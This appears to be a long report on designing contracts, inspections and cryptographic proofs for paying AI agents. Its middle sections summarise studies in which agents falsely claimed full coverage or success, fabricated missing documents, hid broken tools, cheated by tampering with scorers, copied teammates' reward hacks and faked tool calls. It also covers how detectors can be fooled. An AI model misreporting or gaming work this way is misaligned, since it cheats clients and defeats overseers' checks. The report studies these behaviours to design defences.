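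Random inspection still helps under that restriction. In an example from Ezra and colleagues, success is worth 1 to the client. The worker can do nothing and succeed a tenth of the time, spend 0.10 and succeed half the time, or spend 0.35 and always succeed. Checking for full effort costs the client 0.10. Without inspection, the client has to pay 0.50 for success and keeps 0.50. If it always inspects, it can pay 0.35 and keeps 0.55 after the cost of the check. Ezra and colleagues calculate that the client keeps 17/28, or about 0.61, with random inspection, but with their numbers, the worker would do better by doing nothing. The client can keep about 0.59 by paying 0.375 and inspecting a third of the time.

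Finding the best random scheme is harder when there are many actions to check. Ezra and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for cases where each additional check costs less than the one before. They also prove that any method needs exponentially many queries for a broader class of costs.

### When inspections accuse honest workers

Suppose an inspection wrongly finds skimming in a share f of honest jobs. The worker then risks losing its money even if it reads everything, so honest work requires m(1 − f)(w + b) to be at least 4. To attract an honest worker, the client must also pay at least 4/(1 − f) dollars, which is 4.44 dollars when f is 0.1 and 8 dollars when f is 0.5.

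That minimum doesn't depend on the size of the bond. On average, an honest worker loses no more with a large bond than with a small one, as long as the client inspects proportionally less often. But the worker has to trust what the client says about the inspection rate and the error rate, and that trust matters more when the bond is larger. Suppose an honest worker is paid 5 dollars and makes a profit of 1. Wrongful findings eliminate that profit if they occur on 5 percent of jobs with a bond of 15 dollars, 1 percent with a bond of 95, or 0.25 percent with a bond of 395. As with the fines in the checking game, a client that keeps forfeited bonds gains from false findings.

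Even when a promise is accurate, a worker may be unable to afford the bond. If the client inspects 1 percent of jobs and wrongly accuses a tenth of the honest workers it inspects, the bond must be about 439 dollars. An honest worker would lose it only once in a thousand jobs, but would then need the profit from more than 400 jobs to replace it. Large bonds therefore favour operators with plenty of capital, who may not be the most careful.

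### Why a client stops inspecting

If the terms work and every worker reads the material in full, each inspection costs the client money and finds no skimming. A client that expects honest work would therefore rather not inspect, and a worker that foresees this will skim. Without a binding promise to inspect, neither honest work by every worker nor constant inspection is stable.

In the remaining equilibrium, the client inspects some jobs and workers skim on some, at rates that leave each side indifferent between its options. With pay of 5 dollars, a bond of 15 and an inspection cost of 4, the client inspects 20 percent of jobs, as before. It is willing to inspect only if the expected recovery covers the cost. Catching a skimmer saves the client 5 dollars in pay and brings in the bond of 15, so skimming must occur in 4/20, or 20 percent, of jobs. If the rules destroy forfeited bonds, catching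 a skimmer saves only the 5 dollars in pay, and the client keeps inspecting only if skimming occurs in 80 percent of jobs. This arithmetic leaves out any value the client gets from correcting a bad list, which would lower both skimming rates.

The parties can avoid the problem by taking the decision away from the client. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) imagined a machine or an urn that both sides know will trigger a check with the agreed probability. A smart contract could do this with a random draw after delivery and pay the inspector from money set aside at the start. The worker must not be able to predict the draw, or it will read carefully only when an inspection is coming.

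Townsend studied income that one party sees and the other can learn only by paying for an audit. When there is no audit, the payment has to be the same whatever income is reported, because the informed party would otherwise report whichever income required the smallest payment. If audits follow a fixed rule, the best contract therefore sets a fixed payment and requires an audit of anyone who claims to have earned too little to make it. Ordinary debt has this form, with bankruptcy as the audit.

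Townsend then showed that random audits can do better. Suppose an agent sells advertising space for a client, and only the agent knows whether it took in 100 dollars or 40. It must hand over 60 dollars in the first case and all 40 in the second. After a good month, the agent keeps 40 dollars if it reports honestly, or 60 if it claims a bad month and nobody checks. If a caught liar forfeits everything, auditing one in three reports of a bad month makes honesty as profitable as lying. In hired work, the worker is tempted to claim success falsely, so the client should audit workers that say they finished.

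*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to companies that sell answers from AI models and could secretly use a cheaper model than the client expects. The client first runs a cheap, rough evaluation, then uses the result to decide whether to pay for a better one. In one case, based on published evaluations of three OpenAI models, the rough signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the client paid 3 cents for a long answer without further checks, but compared each short answer with a reference answer and paid 47 cents if the short answer won. Assuming each winning answer was worth 2 dollars to the client, the client's expected gain was 1 dollar per question, 14 percent more than under the closest alternative without a second stage.

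When a client should run extra tests depends on how much they cost. Using data on models that fix software bugs, Saig and colleagues found that when extra tests were cheap, the client should run them on code that had passed every early test. At higher prices it should run them on code that had failed every early test, and at still higher prices it should run none. The cost of inspection can also cancel out the whole benefit of a job. In one of their examples, the work is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, but a check costs another 1, so the client gains nothing whether or not it buys the work.

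### Whether AI workers respond to the money

Unlike a human contractor, who decides how hard to work and keeps the pay, an AI model decides how to read the contracts while its operator keeps the pay. Earning 10 dollars gives the model no incentive unless its instructions or training tie its behaviour to earnings. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models told to maximize their points responded to payments in a contract, though imperfectly, but this is weak evidence about how a model told only to produce a list would behave.

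The theory fits operators better. An operator chooses which model to run and how much computing to allow it, and a bonus for good results can directly influence both choices. Saig and colleagues assume that providers will choose whatever earns them most. In their case studies, they calculate what such a provider would do, but they don't observe real providers choosing models under the contracts. The assumption seems reasonable for a company with computing bills, but it covers only what the operator controls. If a model habitually skims, a bonus can improve the work only by giving the operator a reason to notice the habit and correct it or switch models.

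A cautious client can leave a margin for workers that may choose an action slightly worse for themselves than the best one. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies contracts that protect the client in this case. If a worker might still skim when reading would earn it up to $1 more, the client has to raise the original bonus of $10 to $12.50.

Copying makes tests easier to beat. Suppose the worker can try lists on the acceptance test in private and submit one that passes. Each skimmed list takes almost no work and has an independent 0.5 chance of passing. With one spare attempt, a skimmer passes with probability 0.75, and a reader that tries a skimmed list after its first list fails passes with probability 0.95. This halves the gap between them, so the bonus must double to 20 dollars. A second spare attempt raises it to 40 dollars. The client can prevent this by keeping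 the test secret and accepting only one submission.

The same ability can make inspection much cheaper. Reading one contract costs about 2 cents, so an evaluator with the worker's model, instructions and records could replay five randomly chosen contracts for 10 cents. If the replay shows whether the worker read each one, a worker that skipped half the contracts is caught 97 percent of the time. A worker that skipped a tenth is caught only 41 percent of the time, but it saved just 40 cents. Skipping is never worthwhile when the pay is 4 dollars or more, even without a bond.

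Comparing answers is much weaker evidence than that, because skimming gets most contracts right. If a skimmer makes 10 errors in 200 contracts, a sample of five includes at least one of them only about 23 percent of the time, so the worker must stand to lose about $17.50 to be deterred from skimming. Language models can also give different answers on different runs, so an honest worker may be accused because of a mismatch. And if the evaluator's copy tends to make the same mistakes as the worker, their agreement is weak evidence that either answer is right. An operator may also refuse to hand over its model, and Saig and colleagues cite research that found it hard to detect a substituted model from its answers alone.

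An operator running many copies of an agent can also cover all their jobs with one deposit. Suppose 100 copies each do a 5-dollar job, skimming a job saves the operator 4 dollars, and the client inspects 5 percent of the jobs. Separate deposits would have to be 75 dollars each, or 7,500 dollars in total, to deter skimming. A single deposit of 400 dollars is enough if the operator forfeits all of it when any copy is caught. Skimming every job would save 400 dollars but lead to almost certain detection, while skimming one job would save 4 dollars at an expected cost of more than 20. The client must be able to establish that all the copies belong to the same operator, which is hard when new identities cost a few cents. A shared deposit also makes false accusations more damaging. If inspections produce false accusations against honest workers a tenth of the time, an honest operator loses the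 400 dollars in about 39 percent of such batches. The expected loss exceeds its 100-dollar profit on the batch, so it would turn the work down.

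## How reliable AI agents' reports of their own work are

When AI agents leave work unfinished, their reports often conceal it. Researchers have found this since late 2025 by comparing thousands of agents' reports with records of what the agents did. If the reports were nearly always true, a client could pay on them and rarely check. That would save money, because tests, inspections and deposits all cost something, while a report comes free with every delivery. On a purchase of a few cents, the report may be the only evidence worth having.

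### Mistaken, incomplete and deceptive reports

If a worker misreads supplier contract 117 and then states that its list is complete, the report is mistaken. If it reads only 150 of the 200 contracts and delivers the list without saying so, the report is incomplete. If it has registered that it read only 150 but writes that it read all 200 to get paid, the report is deceptive.

A record of the files an agent opened can show that its report contains a false statement or omits a gap in the work. Telling a mistake from a lie also requires knowing what the agent believed when it wrote the report, and the record is only indirect evidence of that. The client loses the same amount either way, but the remedies differ. A second reader may catch an honest mistake, but an agent that lies for money must stand to lose something if it is caught.

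### Files that agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the supplier job, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once, nothing was broken, and the prompt asked agents to say how they had scoped the review. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

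The researchers used the transcript of each agent's tool use to determine which files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line unique to that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. An AI judge then compared the final reports with the list of unopened files. Agents falsely claimed full coverage in 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 213, and disclosed it in 152. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent either made a false claim or did not mention the gap ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

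The false claims often concealed poor work. The files contained planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77 percent, but the admission warned their clients.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate part of the review to helper agents, more runs covered every file, but the reports didn't become more honest. When a review was still incomplete, the report was misleading 83 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model.

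This design distinguishes omissions from false claims, but it does not show whether a false claim was a mistake or a lie. Although the evidence against each claim was in the agent's context, a model may lose track of which files it has opened. The rates also come from tasks that the researchers made demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

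### Claims of success after a failure

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that say a task succeeded when it failed. The study's larger data set holds 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations conducted by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A program checked whether the company's database ended in the right state, and in 1,730 cases it did not. Advani sorted the agents' closing messages in these cases by wording. In 616 the agent claimed success, in 753 it acknowledged the failure, and the rest were unclear.

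Agents made false claims after about 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks, although the paper also gives a range of 44 to 52 percent for the two. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the system's state, the figure was 3 percent. Advani hypothesizes that the customer's being able to check explains the lower figure. But the figure rests on 15 false claims in a single set of tasks, which may differ in other ways, so it is too little evidence to conclude that agents report honestly when someone else can check.

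In the second data set, agents built on older models such as GPT-4o carried out tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, then wrote "success" or "fail" in a database. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result, agents had marked 1,425 (75.8 percent) as "success". Advani left out two agent designs that always wrote "success" when they finished, regardless of the outcome.

An agent that wrongly says it has issued a refund may have assumed that its request went through. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of such false claims in the customer-service data, produced long reasoning about why an action should have worked but did not check whether it had. That looks more like carelessness than lying, but the data are not enough to be sure.

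*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that were impossible to complete, which made honest mistakes a less plausible explanation for false reports. In each task, a file-reading tool was broken, a file was irrelevant, an unreadable file had a similarly named decoy beside it, or a document could not be downloaded or did not exist. GPT-5 judged whether the agents disclosed the problem.

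When the reading tool was broken, agents failed to report the fault in 62.5 percent of runs on average, ranging from 27.5 percent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 percent for Kimi-k2. When the requested document did not exist, they fabricated it and passed it off as real in 45 percent of runs. That figure excludes runs where the file or the agent's answer gave any hint that the file was synthetic.

Some logs show that the search found nothing. One agent recorded that it had found no dose for a drug, then gave a specific number. This is the closest any of these studies comes to identifying deception. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which reused the tasks, still argues that a mismatch between record and report doesn't prove intent to deceive. A model might treat a guess as an acceptable way to finish.

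The wording of a job affects how often agents leave failures unreported. When Guo and colleagues removed the demand for a fixed answer format for three of the models, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95 percent to 47.5–72.5 percent. A format with no place to report that a file would not open encourages the agent to guess. Dropping the fixed format is awkward for smart contracts, though, because format is one of the few things they can check cheaply. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still hid the failure in 25 to 50 percent of runs.

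### Reports on real jobs

Those tasks were all artificial, but *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the judgments. They found that 162 reports (37 percent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 of those contained three or more.

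Not every such claim would matter to a client. One agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version of the software.

Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69 percent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had sometimes made real edits and run real tests. One agent merged code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the change to the wrong repository. The test results were real, so a client that asked for them would not necessarily have discovered the mistake.

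The study distinguishes claims that the records contradict from claims that go beyond the records, and does not try to establish intent. It covers developers who agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in private companies. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, so a client might reasonably decide not to challenge a claim on a 10-dollar job.

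### Cheating that passes the test

A worker can also meet the acceptance condition by forbidden means. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

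The table gives the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
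| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An AI agent that cheats on a task may also misreport what it did. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

How often a model cheats also depends on whether it has seen other agents' cheating accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They were told not to write code to satisfy that test, and could instead submit correct code or report the fault. Working alone, agents built on GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams with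 a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat often didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

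Telling an agent the acceptance condition can encourage cheating. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Any contract that pays only when the work meets a stated condition contains such a sentence. Paying for one bad delivery may also make later cheating more likely. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, which is a reason to start each job in a new session. These results all come from programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

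### Why the percentages differ, and whether newer models do better

The headline figures answer different questions.

| Study | What the rate counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of full coverage, or undisclosed gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80% |
| Advani, customer service | Claim of success | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, simulated apps | "Success" recorded | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result | 76% |
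| Guo and colleagues, broken tool | Failure not reported | All runs of an impossible task | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports on real work | 37% |

Even within one study, the rate of false reports depends on the denominator. The 616 false claims in the customer-service data are 36 percent of failures but 6 percent of all runs. The studies also differ in their tasks, the software around the models and the threshold for what counts as a false report. Automated judges and monitors add further errors. The AI Security Institute treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

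Model rankings also differ between studies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments but cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs. Vaid also cites a 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Comparisons within one benchmark are safer. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the best of the newest models rarely cheat, and Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0 percent is far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8 percent, though the two may differ in size as well as age. The evidence that newer models admit unfinished work is weaker. After one of its models made false claims about its actions, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never passed off a fabricated document as the nonexistent one, but in 62.5 percent of runs it still hid that its reading tool was broken.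 Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading about 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. Training may have fixed the habit only in the situations it covered. Neither study included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, whose reporting may be better.

### Detecting a false report

A common measure of a detector is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen false report a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest one. On this measure, random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

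In Advani's customer-service data, no AI model judging whether the task had succeeded scored above 0.65, even when given the full record and the task's exact requirements. The judges took confident closing language as a sign of success. They also tended to rate an honest admission of failure as worse than a false claim, so a client that relied on them would penalize honest agents. The app tasks had no closing language, and there the judges appeared to take long sequences of actions as evidence of completion.

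Simple statistical classifiers did much better than AI judges on tasks they had not seen, scoring about 0.83 on customer service and 0.95 on the apps. If a client had people review the 10 percent of conversations rated most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false claims using the classifier's ratings and 13 percent using the best AI judge's. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also depended on the vocabulary of its field, and its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting honest failure messages in a confident style changed its verdict in 20 to 25 percent of cases, so a worker with a reason to evade it probably could.

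Checking a report claim by claim against the record has given better results. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra and tested it on 2,356 claims from the real reports. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims and was right about 91 percent of the claims it flagged. The same model caught 60 percent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The improvement over Advani's judges may therefore come partly from the method and partly from the newer model or the different task.

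Xu and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of three small open models at successive steps of a task, using 3,210 human-labelled runs. The classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.93, while the best AI judge scored between 0.83 and 0.84. The classifier's risk score often rose before the agent wrote its report, so the researchers could interrupt the agent and make it check its evidence. For one model under pressure to finish, this cut the rate of false reports from 81 to 20 percent.

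A client that hires someone else's agent usually cannot use this method, because the operator controls the model and its internal activity. The operator normally also keeps the record needed for claim-by-claim checking, and can edit it unless something like a signed log prevents this. Agents have tampered with records too. METR, a group that evaluates AI agents, investigated an OpenAI security test and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues.

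### Paying on the report alone

Suppose a client paid for every review in the file-review study except the 152 whose reports admitted a gap. The client would make 988 payments, and 622 of them (63 percent) would be for incomplete reviews. Paying only for reports that explicitly claimed full coverage would hardly help, because 409 of those claims were false and at most 366 could be true.

The same rule would do much better on the customer-service data. Agents succeeded on 8,146 tasks and claimed success on 616 that failed, so about 7 percent of payments would be wrong, leaving aside the unclear messages. How far a client can trust a claim of success depends on both how often the work fails and how honestly the worker reports failure.

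In principle, a bonus could make even a weak report useful. If a reader never admits a gap and a skimmer admits one 20 percent of the time, the formula for the supplier job gives a bonus of 4/0.2, or 20 dollars. At the admission rates of individual models, the bonus would be about 10 dollars for Claude Opus 5 and 104 dollars for GPT-5.6-luna. But nobody in the study was paying agents to claim completion. An operator that loses 20 dollars whenever its agent admits a gap can instruct the agent never to admit one. Readers and skimmers then send the same report, so no bonus can make it useful.

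An admission of unfinished work is easier to believe when it costs the worker money, but a client has reason to lower that cost so that agents will admit when they stop early. Suppose a client pays 5 cents for each of 200 contracts read, inspects 16 percent of jobs, and takes the pay and a 15-dollar bond from any worker it finds has overstated how many it read. An operator then does as well by having its agent read all 200 contracts as by having it skim them, and the same is true if the client instead makes a single payment of 10 dollars for the whole set. If an agent stops after 150 contracts, it can expect 6 dollars from claiming all 200 under either rule. Telling the truth would earn it nothing under the single payment, but 7.50 dollars at 5 cents a contract. Paying per contract makes honesty the better choice for any agent that has read more than 120 contracts, provided that an inspection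 can establish how many it read.

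## Technical proof that work was done

To establish how many contracts an agent read, an inspector needs evidence that the agent's operator could not have made up afterwards. The strongest evidence costs many times as much to produce as the work itself, while the cheapest costs almost nothing but relies on someone being honest.

### Proving that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a worker ran the model it promised and not a cheaper one. The worker first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A commitment is a short fingerprint that the worker cannot later match to different weights. With each answer, the worker supplies a proof that the committed model produced that answer from the client's prompt. The client can check the proof without rerunning the model or holding a copy of it. A zero-knowledge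 proof also hides the weights.

Checking takes little computation because of methods such as sumcheck, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, count among the main building blocks. Most of a model's work is adding up products. Suppose the worker claims that a polynomial g(x, y) adds up to 100 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The worker sends a polynomial s(x), which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The client checks that s(0) + s(1) is 100, picks a random number r, and asks the worker to prove that g(r, 0) + g(r, 1) equals s(r). After a second round, the client has only one value of g to check against the commitment.

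If the true total is not 100, the correct s would fail the first check, so the worker has to send a false one. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random r almost always leaves the worker with another false claim to prove, and the last false claim fails the check against the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For steps that are not sums, the worker shows that each input-output pair is in a fixed table.

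Until recently, such proofs were impractical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a method that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word fragment) for a 7-billion-parameter model. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues) still called the approach infeasible for large models. That November, Solberg's *Sable* proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. The same month, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which handles a much larger model.

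The table compares speeds on a single graphics processor, but the comparison is rough because the processor model, input length and security level vary between rows. The zkLLM and Attestable figures come from Xia and colleagues, who took Attestable's from the vendor's blog. The other two rows come from Solberg.

| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
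| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | 19 MB |

Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving is far slower without a graphics processor. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

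The proofs also differ in what they cover. According to Solberg, by default a FlashProve proof checks one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next, and a reply that the worker cut short passes as a complete one. Sable covers every token, the point where the reply stops, and any random choices, which must follow from an agreed seed. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

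Sable also requires the worker to run a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this version's top choice of token differed from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

A smart contract can't directly check proofs of this size. Checking one of Sable's proofs takes 19 seconds on a processor core, and the file is far too large to put on a blockchain, so the client or another evaluator has to check it and report the result. Solberg plans to replace the proof with a smaller one showing that the check succeeded, but has built only part of that system.

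For the supplier job, if each contract and its answer together came to 4,096 tokens, proving all 200 runs with Sable would cost about $12.80, more than the job pays. With a stronger model that costs $4 to run, the proofs would cost $164 to $200 at the same overhead. The worker could instead commit to all 200 answers and then prove five that the client picks at random, which would cost about $0.32 with Sable. This would catch skipped contracts as often as replaying five runs would, but the client wouldn't need a copy of the model, and an honest worker wouldn't risk being accused because two runs happened to differ.

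Sampling can also work inside a single run. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and reports a single test of this on a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the worker commits to a record of the whole run and reveals the values along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check took 12, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Sampling provides less certainty than a full proof because it can miss a change that affects only a small part of the calculation.

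### Trusted hardware

A worker can avoid most of this overhead by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This procedure, called remote attestation, is available on modern central processors and some AI chips, according to FAR.AI's page for the *AViD Workshop 2026*. Xia and colleagues describe trusted hardware as fast because the model runs normally.

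If the chip's report also covers the input and output, the client learns which program ran, on what, and with what result. The client has to trust the manufacturer, the signing keys and the chip's resistance to tampering.

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone who can open the server can defeat the chip's protection. They did this on current Intel and AMD hardware by placing inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory, and in some cases they recovered keys that sign attestations. Anyone who holds such a key can produce a valid report for a program that never ran. The manufacturers replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

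This matters for hired agents because the agent's operator has a reason to cheat and may own the server. Attestation is still good evidence when a cloud company with no stake in the job controls the machine. When the operator keeps the machine in its own office, the client is relying on the attack being more trouble than the job is worth. The attestation report doesn't normally show where the chip is.

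### Doing the work again

A worker can post its answer with a bond instead of proving it, and let others redo the work. Payment goes ahead unless someone objects in time. Each party records the state of its calculation after every step. If two parties disagree, a referee finds the first step at which their records differ and reruns only that step. The referee halves the range of possible steps with each comparison, so finding one step among a million takes about 20 comparisons. Xia and colleagues note that this method needs just one honest provider among several.

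Having a referee look for the first difference between two parties' work is reliable only if honest parties get identical results, and with language models they often don't. Computers round after each addition, so in standard floating-point arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair is added first. The order can change with the software, the hardware or the number of requests a server handles together. Most of these differences are harmless, but Solberg points out that one different token changes all the text that follows. The referee would then find a difference even though both workers were honest.

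Models also sample tokens randomly by design, but the parties can handle this by agreeing on a random seed. If an agent consults live websites, the pages may have changed by the time someone repeats the work. The challenger then has to reuse the worker's copies and needs some assurance that they are genuine.

A verifier can handle the rounding problem by accepting small differences. *TOPLOC* has the worker save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values as it runs, which an evaluator with the same model can compare with its own. In tests on several types of graphics processor, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and never flagged an honest run. This evidence is statistical, and it may not hold against a worker that designs a substitute to stay within the tolerance. *DiFR* also aims to verify inference despite variation between runs, and *Statistical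 Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (2025) proposes checking samples of work whose results may vary.

### Why checkers stop checking

Any scheme that depends on challengers has the same weakness as a client's own inspections. When cheating is rare, checking is unprofitable, so challengers stop doing it. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. Competition makes the problem worse because challengers have to share the reward.

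Suppose a challenger spends $4 rereading the contracts and receives the worker's $15 bond if it proves cheating. It breaks even only if about 27 percent of workers cheat. If three challengers check every job and split the reward, that figure rises to 80 percent. With four, none would cover its costs even if every worker cheated. A single challenger that could replay five contracts for 10 cents would break even when 0.7 percent of workers cheat, assuming the replay always caught them. Cheaper checks and larger rewards lower the rate of cheating at which challengers break even, but that rate never reaches zero.

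If the client pays checkers for every job they examine, whether or not they find a fault, the checkers could approve everything without looking. To prevent this, the client can plant jobs with known faults and fine any checker that passes one. If one job in 50 has a planted fault, a fine of 5 dollars makes a 10-cent check worth doing, while a 4-dollar check needs a fine of 200 dollars. The planted jobs must look like ordinary ones. Cryptographic proofs largely avoid this problem because the worker does most of the computation and the client can check each proof in seconds.

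### Signed logs and proofs of web data

Signing a log of everything an agent did adds almost no overhead. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a signed record that contains fingerprints of the agent's inputs, outputs, instructions and tool settings. The signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entries were true. If the operator holds the signing key, faked tool calls like those METR found would also carry valid signatures.

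A signature from the tool's provider is better evidence. In the supplier job, the client's own file server can record that it sent contract 117 to the worker at 10:02, and the worker cannot invent that entry. The log would show if a worker downloaded only 150 of the 200 contracts, but not if it downloaded them all and gave its model only the passages containing the word "renewal".

When the data come from someone else's website, the worker's copy of a page proves little. In an ordinary secure connection, the website and the visitor share the same secret keys, so a worker visiting the site could forge its replies. TLSNotary, a protocol that Goenka and colleagues include in their design, divides the visitor's keys between the worker and a notary so that neither can forge a reply alone. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange without reading it, and the worker later reveals only the parts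 the client needs, such as an order number but not an address.

The client must trust that the notary and the worker are not colluding. The proof also covers only what the website sent, so if a shop's page gives the wrong price, TLSNotary proves only that the page gave that price. Goenka and colleagues consider a full notarized session too costly for payments below about 10 dollars.

### Tying the proof to the payment

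A worker that can prove its result meets the acceptance condition can exchange the result for money without an evaluator. The worker encrypts the result and publishes a fingerprint of the decryption key. It then proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted file contains a valid result and that the key with this fingerprint decrypts it. The client locks the payment in a transaction that pays the worker for revealing that key, so the worker cannot collect without handing over the result. In 2016 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell used this method to buy the solution to a Sudoku puzzle for 0.1 bitcoin.

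Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, extend the idea to any online service by using trusted hardware in place of the zero-knowledge proof. The client puts money into a payment channel, an account on a blockchain whose balance the parties can update privately and settle once at the end. A program called the vault manages the channel for the client. Both the vault and the worker's service run in trusted hardware, and each request goes through four steps:

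1. The vault sets aside the price and forwards the request.
2. The worker's hardware runs the service and encrypts the result with a new secret. It also produces an incomplete signature that only this secret can complete.
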